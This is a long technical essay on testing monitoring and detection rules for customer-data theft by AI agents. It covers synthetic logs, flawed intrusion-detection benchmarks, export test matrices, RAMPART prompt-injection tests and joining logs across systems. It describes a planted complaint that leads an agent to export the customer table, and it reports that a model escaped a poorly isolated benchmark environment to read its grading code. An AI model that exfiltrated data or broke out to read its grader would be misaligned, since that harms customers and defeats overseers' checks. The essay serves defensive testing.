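Authorised bulk jobs also read canary records. The nightly backup copies all 40. The month-end job checks 3,000 addresses, and if those are effectively random, the formula gives a 78% chance of a false alarm each month. A job that rebuilds the search index reads every canary and copies it into the index. A support agent that searches for a common surname may then retrieve one while doing ordinary work.

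The retailer can exempt only the copies that go to the approved backup or index location, instead of exempting the backup and indexing accounts entirely. A canary found anywhere else, such as in an outgoing email, would still raise an alert.

All of this requires a log or scanner that shows which records moved, so a database log that holds only row counts is not enough. Some canaries don't need such a log because they raise an alert when somebody tries to use them. Examples are an email address that nobody has a reason to write to and an API key that grants no access. The Drift thief mainly wanted credentials from support tickets and might have tried a planted key, but the alert would have come after the tickets were stolen.

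### The DARPA evaluations

Synthetic logs have a longer and more troubled history. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Because real traffic was too private to share, the laboratory synthesised both the normal activity and the attacks. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a test bed that imitated a small government site. It produced three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Two of the training weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. Reported false alarms were low, at fewer than ten a day.

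McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, objected that nobody had shown those false-alarm figures to be meaningful. False alarms come from background traffic, so the evaluators needed to show that detectors would behave the same way on synthetic and real backgrounds. McHugh found no published evidence that they had. Real networks also carry "crud", odd but legitimate traffic such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and the published descriptions gave no sign that the laboratory had simulated it.

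The traffic volume also looked wrong. McHugh calculated average rates of about 9 to 51 kilobits a second on four days of the 1998 training data, for a site that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits a second. The attacks included 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine but only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attack in practice. McHugh's answer to whether these flaws mattered was "Perhaps and perhaps not", and he put the burden of proof on the evaluators.

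Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the flaws could matter a great deal. They built a detector that "could not possibly work". It looked at one byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value it had never had in training. They ran it on the simulated traffic, then again after mixing in real traffic from a university server.

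| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks detected, of 177 | False alarms | Mixed traffic: attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |

The best version detected 45% of the attacks, which would have put it among the top systems of 1999, when the four best detected 40% to 55%. It worked because the simulated traffic varied too little. The attack-free weeks contained only 29 outside addresses that opened connections, so almost any attacker's address was new. The university server's traffic had 24,924 such addresses, and more than half of them appeared only in the second half of the data. Once real traffic was in the training set, that third byte had already taken every value the attackers used, so none of their values were new.

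The time-to-live byte, a counter that limits how long a packet can circulate, contained a different artefact. Its value was one lower in hostile packets than in the background traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different machines. The university traffic came from one server and was about three years newer, so some differences may be due to place and date, but these could hardly explain a fall from 79 detections to none.

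Tests of agents can go wrong in the same way. If the testers launch every staged export from one laptop, a trained detector can score well by recognising the laptop. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, noted that the 1999 DARPA data was still widely used despite its known artefacts, many of which their own tool extracted easily.

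### Invented employees

The CERT insider-threat data covers misuse by staff, which is closer to the retailer's problem. It contains the logins, emails, web visits, file accesses and device use of invented employees. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain that they used synthetic data because suitable real data was so hard to obtain, and they discuss the limits of such data and what "realism" should mean. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues combined synthetic and real data in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. They wrote fictional stories of malicious insiders and injected the resulting activity into the logs of real users, so the data had a realistic background and known thefts.

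CERT's text is plainly artificial. One sample email pastes together sentences about a nineteenth-century ballet. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on it by having language-model agents play the employees. They simulated a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees, for a month. Every employee had a role, a personality and a separate computing environment. The agents planned their days, held meetings, wrote emails and used a browser, a terminal and files. Alongside their normal duties, some carried out attacks drawn from 15 types, including data theft and sabotage. Because the attacks were scheduled, the software could label the logs automatically.

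Yu and colleagues then trained four existing detectors on each dataset and measured their F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate and equal 1 for a perfect detector. The detectors scored lower on Chimera's logs than on CERT's. The abstract gives averages of 0.83 for Chimera and 0.99 for CERT, but the detailed results average about 0.76 and 0.93.

The results were more worrying when detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Three of the four detectors trained on CERT flagged every case in Chimera's logs, authorised or not. When trained on Chimera and tested on CERT, the same three types found only 20% to 50% of the attacks. The fourth did better when trained on Chimera, but almost as badly as the others when trained on CERT. These failures show that a detector's results on one synthetic dataset can be nearly worthless as a guide to its results elsewhere.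 They don't establish which dataset is closer to a real company, since both are synthetic.

The simulated activity also varied with the choice of language model. Agents run by DeepSeek finished work at 22:47 on average, about three hours later than those run by OpenAI's model, apparently because they got stuck in loops revising documents. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2,829 messages, compared with 349 for Google's. A rule that flags out-of-hours access would have had a different false-alarm rate in each simulation, for reasons unrelated to how people work.

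### Two simulators from 2026

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) uses language models only to write the text of messages and documents, while conventional software decides everything that happens. This keeps a chat thread and a ticket from giving different times for the same incident, as they might if a model invented both. The data covers 51 simulated days and 2,904 log records, of which 106 belong to three insiders. In one scenario, no single step looks like a complete theft, because the insider copies 15 to 80 files after hours, compresses them into an archive on another day, and later moves the archive to a cloud folder or a removable drive.

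Flynt had ten language models review the logs and scored them on two of the insiders. All ten found both and pieced together the three-step theft, but only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided accusing an employee whose account the thief had taken over. Before any misuse began, eight of the models each wrongly flagged about 2% of innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39 of 48. Because the sample is small, one false alarm among 48 people is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

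The perfect scores on the three-step theft are also weak evidence that the models could reconstruct such a theft from the retailer's logs, because they may have relied partly on hints that a real log would lack. Flynt kept the labels in a separate file, but the visible record of the final step has a field with the day the theft began, which Flynt calls a deliberate breadcrumb. Every anomalous login also has a field indicating that no follow-up activity is expected.

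In LEGION, a benchmark by Amouyal and colleagues, only the scoring software can read the fields that identify an attack. The benchmark also includes harmless activity designed to look like an attack, such as late-night sessions, logins while travelling and bulk file operations. When an account is under attack, normal work continues on the account between the attacker's actions, which makes the attack harder to pick out. Ten of the 74 attack scenarios involve data theft.

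The test measures how well agents investigate an alert, not whether a threshold should have raised one. Across five designs, the agents found 82% to 88% of the addresses and other traces that identified the attack, but their precision, the share of what they reported that was correct, was only 61% to 72%. Tripling the harmless activity added as decoys barely affected one design, whose precision fell from 69% to 67%. The agent may have handled the decoys well, or it may rarely have come across them, because each investigation starts from an alert that names a suspicious account or address.

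### Checking synthetic logs against real ones

Expert opinion is the easiest way to check whether synthetic logs are realistic, but it is a poor one. Yu and colleagues asked five security experts to rate the realism of individual log entries from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Average rating | Daily pattern of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Chimera | 4.20 | Similar to a normal workday |
| TWOS, from a competition among students | 4.25 | Spread over all 24 hours |
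| CERT | 1.78 | Similar to a normal workday |

The experts mostly judged whether the text made sense. They rated TWOS highest, although its users worked around the clock, and CERT lowest, although its hours looked normal. The daily pattern matters a great deal for a rule that counts records per day, which doesn't use the text.

A simple classifier can test how closely synthetic sessions resemble real ones. The testers mix equal numbers of real and synthetic authorised sessions, remove obvious giveaways such as dates, and train the classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart. They then try it on, say, 400 sessions it wasn't trained on. A classifier that picked at random would be right about half the time, and would exceed 54% in only about one test in 20. If the classifier scores 95%, the testers look at which fields it used. They might find that synthetic sessions always start exactly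 on the minute and never contain a failed query, in which case they correct both and repeat the test. A score near 50% is encouraging, but it covers only the fields they gave the classifier, and a more powerful classifier might still find a difference.

Mahoney and Chan's useless detector is also a good check on the staged thefts. The retailer could build a rule that uses only a feature irrelevant to theft, such as the version of the client software. If that rule flags the staged exports much more often than expected by chance, the testers have left an artefact in them, and any trained detector's results are suspect until the testers remove it.

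The most direct check is whether a rule has the same false-alarm and detection rates on real logs as on synthetic ones. Suppose the retailer sets a threshold using 1,000 synthetic authorised sessions, 2 of which raise an alert, then runs the rule unchanged on 1,000 real authorised sessions. If 31 of those raise an alert, the synthetic sessions are too uniform, and the retailer should discard the 0.2% false-alarm rate. Since it has few real thefts to compare, it can check the detection rate by adding the same invented exports to both sets of logs.

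*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulated cloud provider that produces 415,040 log events a day. The study used the CERT data to test whether its results carried over to another generator. It based claims about real behaviour on real logs, including 58 days of logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory. A company can go further by using its own logs, though privacy is the main obstacle. *From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* (2026) describes a way to anonymise a financial organisation's production logs while keeping the connections between events that an investigator needs.

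Mixing real activity into the synthetic logs, as Mahoney and Chan did, fixes many artefacts at once, but real activity has no reliable labels. They searched the university traffic they were using as normal background and found 33 suspicious web requests, including an attempt to find a back door left by a computer worm.

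## Simulating normal work and injecting exports

A simulated test combines ordinary, authorised tasks, which should not trigger the monitoring rule, with injected exports, which are unauthorised reads and transfers that should trigger it. Testers first run the ordinary tasks alone to measure the false-alarm rate, then add the exports while ordinary work continues. Testing an export on an otherwise idle system would prove little, because almost any rule can detect it there.

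Simulating normal work is easier to get wrong than injecting exports. Testers who assume that an agent answers each question with one query will simulate far too few queries.

### What agent work looks like to a database

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) recorded how OpenAI's o3 model handled 22 tasks that each combined data from two databases, with two attempts per task. The model averaged 12.67 database queries per attempt. About seven explored the tables and columns, about four attempted part of the answer, and only 1.26 attempted the whole answer. The Salesloft Drift thief also spent days listing and counting data before exporting it, so a rule that fires on exploratory queries will also fire on legitimate agents learning what a database contains.

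Agents also repeat each other's work. Liu and colleagues had a smaller model make 50 independent attempts at each question in a public benchmark, then broke the queries into their component steps. Often, fewer than 10–20% of the steps were distinct. If five agents each read the same 300 customers, the log shows 1,500 rows read but only 300 distinct customers.

Newer models behave similarly. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 104 questions, on which three agents averaged 9 to 10 database queries per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 38.5 on the hardest question. Exploration made up 22% to 51% of the agents' tool calls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro once made 100 calls at once. For one group of questions, agents retrieved 95 MB of text about software vulnerabilities, more than twice the size of the retailer's whole customer table.

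Data volumes also vary widely between authorised tasks. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) gave agents 210 analysis tasks at a simulated food delivery company. Over 9,869 runs, the agents' queries scanned 986 TiB, or about 100 GiB per run. For every model, the median run cost less than the mean, because a few runs scanned far more than the rest. The most expensive run, by Muse Spark 1.3, scanned about 17 times that model's median and roughly twice the size of the database. These figures measure bytes scanned rather than bytes returned, but many databases log only bytes scanned.

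Rules that flag activity at unusual hours depend on when agents normally work. On the production platform in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), agents started 35.8% of tasks. These were spread more evenly over 24 hours than the tasks people started, which followed the working day. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines a day of activity from three deployed agents and finds that sessions sit idle for far longer than they run. A session may therefore start on Friday and resume on Monday.

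### Choosing the ordinary tasks

These measurements suggest a workload with many ordinary support tickets and a smaller number of harder tasks:

| Authorised task | Why a rule might fire |
|---|---|
| Question about unfamiliar tables | Many small queries, including counts of whole tables |
| Several agents started at once on one question | A burst of queries that return the same rows |
| Retries after an error | The log counts the same records at each attempt |
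| Cleaning free-text fields | A very large read for a short answer |
| Migration to a new database | Every record moves, and no earlier migration exists for comparison |
| Re-indexing | One job reads the whole table |
| Month-end address check | 3,000 records in a day, 12 times a year |
| Reproducing a fault on a database copy | A new copy of a sensitive table appears, then disappears |
| Scheduled night task | Activity outside office hours |
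| Session resumed after a weekend | Two bursts of reading, days apart, in one session |

Simulated normal work should include database copies because agents make many of them. *BranchBench* (2026) describes single agents that create thousands of branches, which are trial copies they can change without affecting the original. At Neon, a database company, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid changes 50 times as often. A monitoring rule that treats every branch as a bulk copy would fire constantly during normal work.

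Retries alone can push an agent over a row limit. Suppose the support agent requests 240 customer records and the reply gets corrupted on the way back. After three retries, the database log shows 960 records, which exceeds the daily limit of 934, although the agent received only 240 different ones. Testers can cause such errors with Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, which has a test plugin that either cancels a tool call or corrupts its response. This test needs corrupted responses, because a cancelled call never reaches the database and adds nothing to the log.

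The mix of tasks affects the measured false-alarm rate. Suppose the rule fires on none of 700 routine tickets and on 15 of 300 harder tasks (5%), for an overall false-alarm rate of 1.5% in the test. If harder tasks make up only 2% of live sessions, the estimated live rate is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. However, 700 routine tickets without a false alarm are too few to rule out a rate of 0.4% on such tickets, so the live rate could be about 0.5%. The retailer should report the results for the two groups separately.

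### Four places to run the test

| Setting | What a good result proves | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored log lines | The rule's logic is correct | Whether real systems write such lines |
| Replay of past logs | The rule copes with real past work | Whether it works with today's agents and systems |
| Copy of the live environment | Real tools produce the logs that the rule needs | Whether the live settings are the same |
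| Live system, alerts recorded but not sent | The rule works on current activity | Whether anyone responds to an alert |

A unit test runs the rule on a few stored log lines and compares the results with the correct ones. With a daily limit of 934 records, the rule should trigger at a total of 935 but not at 934. Other log lines cover a missing row count, a count stored as text and a session that runs past midnight. The tests take seconds, so they can run whenever somebody edits the rule.

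A rule can pass every such test and still never fire in practice. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a rule that fires when a listed AI program, such as Claude or Cursor, opens, creates or modifies a sensitive file. As of January 2026, however, Elastic's software reported only file creation on Linux. A stored log line showing Claude opening a browser's password file on Linux would trigger the rule, even though no Linux machine would have sent that line.

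Replaying past logs, such as last quarter's, through a detection rule tests it against activity from storms, sales campaigns and odd requests that nobody would think to simulate. The replay must preserve both the time of each event and the time its log entry reached the SIEM. If the rule checks the last five minutes of activity but entries arrive seven minutes late, it will miss them in live use. A replay from a file sorted by event time would hide this fault.

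Past logs also lack reliable labels. In one Argo-Bench task, which uses simulated data, a delivery company's risk system had warned 659 couriers and removed 203 of them, nearly all thieves. Of the 456 couriers it kept, 254 were also thieves. GPT-6 Astra trained a detector on this history, treating the remaining couriers as honest, and caught none of the 78 thieves it was looking for. Similarly, if testers tune a rule to raise no alerts on any session without a past alert, it may fail to detect thefts like those that went unnoticed in the logs.

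In **a copy of the live environment**, the agent reads synthetic records through its real tools, so the test can expose the logging gaps described earlier. The copy needs the same audit settings as the live system. It also needs some history, because a rule based on a 60-day median can't be calculated on the first day without earlier data. The testers can import the daily totals from the live system.

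The copy must also prevent agents from accessing the test's labels and schedule. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that during the development of Argo-Bench, one model escaped a poorly isolated environment and read the code that graded it. They moved the final runs to isolated environments without internet access.

A rule can be tested on the live system by running it on current activity and sending its alerts to a separate list, without notifying the analysts. This gives the most trustworthy false-alarm rate, and injecting exports of synthetic records can show how long an alert takes to appear. The older rules must stay on during the test, and somebody should read the list every day because an alert may point to a real theft.

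Using the four settings in this order makes sense because the first requires almost no resources and the last affects live systems. When a later setting reveals a fault, the testers can save the log lines that caused it and add them to the unit tests.

### A matrix of exports

The retailer varies four properties of the injected exports and chooses three values for each:

- **Size:** 200, 3,000 or 80,000 records
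- **Duration:** one session, one day or five days
- **Destination:** an outside email address, an unapproved internal folder, or the agent's reply to an employee who shouldn't have the data
- **Identity:** the support agent, a reporting agent, or a new agent with no history

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen ones are enough to cover every pair of values, such as each size with each destination.

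The support agent keeps its daily limit of 934. Suppose the reporting agent typically reads 5,000 records a day and has a limit of 9,000. The new agent reads about 300 and has a fixed cap of 1,000. A separate destination rule fires on any export of customer data to an outside address.

| Case | Records | Duration | Destination | Identity | Rule that should fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | One session | Outside email | Support agent | Destination |
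| 2 | 200 | One day | Internal folder | Reporting agent | None |
| 3 | 200 | Five days | Reply | New agent | None |
| 4 | 3,000 | One session | Internal folder | New agent | Volume |
| 5 | 3,000 | One day | Reply | Support agent | Volume |
| 6 | 3,000 | Five days | Outside email | Reporting agent | Destination |
| 7 | 80,000 | One session | Reply | Reporting agent | Volume |
| 8 | 80,000 | One day | Outside email | New agent | Both |
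| 9 | 80,000 | Five days | Internal folder | Support agent | Volume |

The rules should catch seven of the nine exports, but 78% is not a meaningful detection rate because the testers chose the export sizes. Both expected misses are small exports that stay inside the company. The retailer can accept that gap or add a rule that counts customers outside the ticket. Only the destination rule should catch cases 1 and 6, so an exception to that rule would let both go undetected.

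The testers must record which rule fired, not only whether an alert appeared. If somebody forgot to add new agents to the destination rule, the volume cap would still raise an alert in case 8. No other case would reveal the mistake, because none has a new agent sending data outside. The retailer therefore adds a tenth case in which the new agent emails 200 records to an outside address. The original nine cases cover every pair of values but not every group of three, so any rule that depends on three conditions needs its own case.

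Some cases, like the nightly backup, also need an authorised counterpart. For case 8, this might be an approved transfer of the whole customer table to a new courier company.

### Repetitions and unseen cases

Testers can inject an export with a script that calls the agent's tools using the agent's credential and reads exactly 3,000 records, or they can get the agent itself to carry out the export. The script is easier to repeat, but it tests only the query pattern its author thought of.

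Agents carry out the same task in different ways. In the data benchmark, GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that did everything, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the work into many small commands. A single agent's results also vary. In one of the Argo-Bench fraud tasks, GPT-6 Astra froze payments to all ten groups of fraudulent restaurants and to no innocent restaurant at its low and high reasoning settings, but failed to do so at its medium and highest settings. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each setting once and warn that one run is weak evidence of reliability.

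Suppose the rule fires in every repetition of a case. The true detection rate for that case could still be well below 100%, by the same reasoning as the earlier 3/n rule for false alarms:

| Repetitions, all detected | Lower 95% bound on the detection rate | Runs for 10 cases | Runs for all 81 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 50 | 405 |
| 10 | 74% | 100 | 810 |
| 30 | 90% | 300 | 2,430 |
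| 59 | 95% | 590 | 4,779 |

Repeating each of the ten cases 30 times is a reasonable target. Three of the cases last five days, so running any one of them 30 times in a row would take 150 days, and the retailer needs to run several copies of the environment at once. Repetitions add information only if the agent's behaviour or the ordinary work around it changes between runs, because a script run against the same background logs always gives the same result.

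An entire batch of runs can also fail. If the test credential expires overnight, every agent stops at its first query, the rule triggers no alerts, and the ordinary workload appears to cause no false alarms. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) recommends checking each batch for errors, early refusals and failed logins, and discarding or rerunning invalid batches before interpreting the results.

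As with thresholds, the final test needs cases that nobody used to tune the rule. Otherwise, a destination rule that lists only the testers' own mailbox could pass every matrix case that depends on it and still miss every real theft. Argo-Bench addresses this with two simulated worlds. Anyone can practise on the public one, but official scores come from a private one with different customers, couriers and answers.

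The retailer can do the same on a small scale by having someone other than the rule's author prepare a second set of exports with new sizes, addresses and tickets. Once the author uses a failed case to fix the rule, that case becomes part of the tuning set and the testers need a replacement.

New cases don't help if they share an artefact, as the DARPA attacks did. In Argo-Bench, ordinary refunds charged restaurants 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an item's price, but the software that injected extra refunds used other percentages. Of 424,807 refunds of that type, 664 had one of those other percentages, and all 664 belonged to the 98 restaurants that the software had altered, so an agent could find every suspect restaurant in one search. Tomitsuka and colleagues disclose the flaw and do not claim that the successful methods would work on real fraud.

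### Attack-simulation tools

Security teams have free tools that imitate attackers. Atomic Red Team is a library of small scripts that each carry out one technique from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue on an ordinary computer. Stratus Red Team does the same for cloud accounts, and its tests include sharing a database snapshot with an outside account. MITRE Caldera controls a program on each test machine and can run several techniques in sequence, which imitates an intruder more closely than single techniques do.

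These tools are good for checking that computers and cloud services send their logs and that the standard rules fire. The Stratus snapshot test, for instance, could expose a gap in the retailer's cloud logs in minutes. But all three focus on machines and cloud accounts. They don't include a support agent, a ticket queue or 60 days of normal reading, so the retailer has to write its own tests to check whether a rule would fire when the agent reads 3,000 customers' records through its approved search tool.

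Agent Egress Bench is closer to the problem. It has 197 cases in 18 categories, including the theft of secrets, according to the tl;dr sec security newsletter's issue *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*. It tests the firewall, proxy or scanner between an agent and the network, not the agent's own judgement. Its optional scoring program reports detection and false positives separately. The categories the newsletter lists concern what requests contain and how they travel, so the benchmark probably does little to test volume rules that depend on an agent's history.

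### Microsoft's RAMPART

RAMPART is a free framework for testing how safely an agent behaves. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), it builds on PyRIT, Microsoft's earlier tool for red-teaming AI systems, and lets engineers run attacks as automatic tests whenever they change an agent. Engineers write the tests in pytest, a common Python testing tool, and supply an adapter that connects the agent to the framework.

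Microsoft's *Overview* divides the tests into attacks, which check for behaviour the agent should avoid, and probes, which check for behaviour it should show. The only attack the page lists is cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. In a typical test, the tester plants an instruction in a document and asks the agent to summarise quarterly reports. The test fails if the agent calls its email tool. Microsoft's *Behavioral Probe* recommends using probes to check that an agent still does its proper work after a change.

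The result depends on what the adapter can observe. An adapter may report tool calls and their side effects, only tool calls, or only the agent's text. If it reports only text, the check for a tool call always comes back negative, even if the agent has emailed the whole customer table. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* therefore warns that an empty list means "no observations", not that nothing happened.

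RAMPART can repeat a test with a fresh session each time. Microsoft's announcement gives the example of requiring safe behaviour in at least 80% of runs. An agent that is safe only 70% of the time would have a 38% chance of passing such a test with ten runs, and about an 8% chance with 50. In Microsoft's documentation, *pytest Integration* repeats the 80% example but also lists a conflicting rule that any unsafe run fails the whole group. A team should check which rule its version applies before relying on the result.

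For the retailer, RAMPART's main limitation is that it evaluates the agent rather than the monitoring. If the agent ignores the planted instruction, RAMPART records a success, but the session counts as "not tested" for the detection rule. Improving the model can therefore reduce how much the monitoring is tested. Scripted exports fill that gap because they don't depend on the agent following the instruction.

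The retailer could also adapt RAMPART by writing a probe that checks for an expected alert in the SIEM. The framework normally evaluates each turn of the conversation as soon as the agent replies, so the probe would have to wait for the alert, perhaps for several minutes.

### Finding a rule that has stopped working

A detection rule that passed every test in March may no longer work in June. For example, somebody might rename a log field, a collector might run out of disk space, or an administrator might disable the rule during maintenance and forget to turn it back on. In each case, analysts see no alerts, just as they would if nobody had stolen any data.

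tl;dr sec summarises a proposal by Phil Venables, called Control Reliability Engineering, to treat a failed security control as seriously as a breach. One part of it is to inject synthetic events regularly to catch silent failures. *Force 4*, an essay on security controls, makes the same recommendation. Such tests belong to what O'Reilly's *The Case for Security Chaos Engineering* defines as security chaos engineering, the search for failed controls through deliberate experiments.

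The retailer could schedule two harmless exports every night from a test agent that can reach only synthetic records:

| Nightly event | Rule that should fire |
|---|---|
| 5,000 records to an approved internal folder | Volume |
| 20 records to an outside mailbox that the retailer owns | Destination |

A single large export to the outside mailbox would trigger both rules, and someone who checked only for "an alert" might not notice that one had failed. The volume event is five times the test agent's cap of 1,000, so a missing alert points to a fault rather than chance. A program outside the SIEM should check for both alerts and notify the team if either fails to arrive within about 15 minutes. Otherwise, one failure in the SIEM could disable both the rule and the check.

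With a nightly test, a broken rule goes unnoticed for at most about a day, and for half a day on average. A weekly test would raise the average to three and a half days. But the nightly events cover only one database and one account, so a missing log on another database would remain hidden. The retailer should rotate the events through its databases and occasionally use the support agent's own credential, but exclude the resulting records from the agent's baseline.

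The analysts shouldn't have to review the same two alerts every morning. Software can close them if the account, number of records, destination and time all match the schedule. It should do so only after the rule has fired, because an exemption inside the rule would defeat the test. Any other activity by the test agent should go to an analyst, since a thief could otherwise use that account unnoticed.

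Scheduled events don't replace the full suite. Most of the changes that call for rechecking a threshold also call for rerunning parts of the suite, as do a few others:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Rule, threshold or exception | Log-line tests, replay, and the matrix of exports |
| Log format, field name or collection software | Log-line tests with newly captured lines, and both nightly events at once |
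| Model, prompt or tool | Ordinary workload, and exports carried out by the agent |
| Table names, descriptions or structure | Ordinary workload, especially questions about unfamiliar tables |
| New agent or program | Every rule that identifies agents by name |

The log-line tests need newly captured lines because old lines keep the old format, so tests that use them will still pass after the live log format changes. Agent logs are likely to change because the OpenTelemetry formats described earlier are still under development.

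Different agents can produce very different traffic from the same questions. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) compares four systems on 50 questions. Two ran a median of 4 database queries per question, and the other two ran medians of 18 and 20. A per-session query limit that suited one of the first two would trigger constant alerts if the retailer switched to one of the others.

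Even documentation affects the traffic. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, removing the descriptions and hints that came with the databases raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average from 24.9 tool calls per attempt to 34.2. Deleting an outdated guide to the customer tables may therefore trigger many alerts, even if the agent and the rule stay the same.

Rules that rely on names can fail without any visible change in traffic. Elastic's rule for AI programs uses a fixed list of process names. If a developer installs a program that isn't on the list, or a supplier renames one that is, the rule won't raise an alert for it. A nightly test that uses a listed program would still pass, so the retailer should test each new agent separately when it arrives.

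## Joining logs from several systems

A single log rarely shows a whole theft, because separate systems record the agent's task, the credential it used, the rows it read and where the data went. Log correlation joins these entries into a record of one session. Any rule that compares the task with the data read and its destination depends on this correlation.

### One session in four logs

In the earlier case, the manager asks for the weekly summary and one complaint contains an attacker's instructions. Suppose all of the agent's outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a server that forwards and logs it.

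| Time (UTC) | System | What the line records | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Agent platform | Manager asks for a summary of late deliveries | 7c1e |
| 09:00:03 | Identity system | Support agent 4 receives a token | 7c1e |
| 09:00:41 | Database | Support agent 4 reads 80,000 rows of the customer table | 7c1e |
| 09:01:15 | Outgoing proxy | Agent server sends 40 MB to an outside address | 7c1e |

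The first two lines are routine. The third might belong to an approved migration, and the fourth might be a batch of photographs for the courier. When joined, the four lines show a task that needed 240 complaints, but also a read of the whole customer table and, 34 seconds later, a transfer of exactly that table's size.

The retailer's volume and destination rules would each fire here without a join, but an analyst would see two alerts that seem unrelated. The join matters more for small thefts. If the agent had read 200 customer records and pasted them into a reply to the wrong employee, neither rule would fire. A joined record would still show that the agent had read the customer table while summarizing complaints.

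The last column holds a trace identifier, which the platform generates at random when the request arrives and passes along with every call. Each system copies it into its own log. In the widely used W3C Trace Context format, the identifier has 32 hexadecimal digits, shortened here to four. Each step, or span, also has its own identifier and records which step started it, so an analyst can reconstruct which call caused which even if the systems' clocks differ.

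In practice, the identifier is often missing from some of the logs. Many audit logs have no field for it, and a network device can't read it inside an encrypted connection. The security team then has to link the logs in pairs using whatever values each pair shares, and any of these values can match the wrong session. A token number may link the platform to the identity system, an account name may link the identity system to the database, and a machine's address and the time may link the database to the network.

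OpenTelemetry's formats cover part of this chain. Its method of passing trace identifiers between programs is stable, but its conventions for agents are not. The agent conventions define one span for running an agent and another for executing a tool, so a database query can appear beneath the tool call that caused it. The database conventions make the number of rows returned an optional field, so a retailer that accepted all the defaults could get a linked trace with no row count. The agent fields described earlier identify the agent and the conversation, but the employee's name has to come from another log.

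Many companies keep only a sample of their traces because they use them to find slow requests. If the retailer keeps 5%, there is a 95% chance that it keeps no trace of a theft in a single session. Sampling can weaken other monitoring too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic had a monitor review 0.2% of one category of its internal traffic, and the cyber incidents that worried it most all occurred in that category. At that rate, an agent would have to make about 346 requests before the monitor had an even chance of reviewing at least one. The retailer should keep every trace identifier in its audit logs, even if it discards most of the detailed traces.

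### Four ways to break the join

The retailer can repeat the session above in a test environment and introduce one fault at a time.

Suppose the ticket tool connects to the database through one service account shared by all 12 support agents and drops the trace identifier. If the agents handle 300 four-minute sessions in a ten-hour day, an average of two are running at any moment. Assuming sessions start independently, the chance that no other session was running at 09:00:41 is only about 14%. Otherwise, the account and time match at least two sessions, and an analyst can't tell which one read the table. Separate accounts solve this. The tool can also add the trace identifier to each query as a comment, which the database then logs with the query text.

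A clock error can make events appear out of order. If the database's clock is 60 seconds fast, it stamps the read 09:01:41, 26 seconds after the transfer. A rule that requires a large read followed by a transfer then doesn't match. The trace identifier would still group the lines correctly, so a rule that uses it shouldn't require the read to come first. Without the identifier, the retailer has to accept matches up to a minute earlier or later, which raises the average number of candidate sessions from two to three.

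Logs also arrive late. If database lines take five minutes to reach the SIEM and proxy lines take ten, a join that runs once at 09:06 finds the read but not the transfer. A join that waits for the proxy line can't raise an alert until 09:11. A better design raises an alert on the read at 09:06 and increases its severity when the transfer appears. The test should check that the late proxy line updates the existing alert instead of creating a second one.

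The fourth fault is a missing field. If the row count is empty, the volume rule doesn't fire. The proxy's byte count can serve as a fallback, because the whole customer table is 40 MB, though compression would make the transfer smaller. A missing trace identifier can do more damage. Many joins keep only the sessions that have a line in every log (inner joins), so they drop an incomplete session from the results. An outer join keeps the session and leaves the missing fields empty.

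Missing identifiers add up across logs. If each of the four logs independently lacks the identifier on 5% of its lines, only 81% of sessions join completely.

### Counting known reads

Testers measure coverage by performing a known number of reads and looking for them in every log. Suppose a test agent runs ten sessions. In each, it makes ten reads of 50 synthetic records and sends one file to an outside mailbox that the retailer owns.

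| Log | Expected | Found | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | 100 read calls | 100 | None |
| Identity system | 10 tokens | 10 | None, but two lack a trace identifier |
| Database | 5,000 rows | 5,200 | Four retries |
| Outgoing proxy | 10 transfers | 9 | One line lost in collection |
| Complete joined sessions | 10 | 7 | The lost line and the two missing identifiers |

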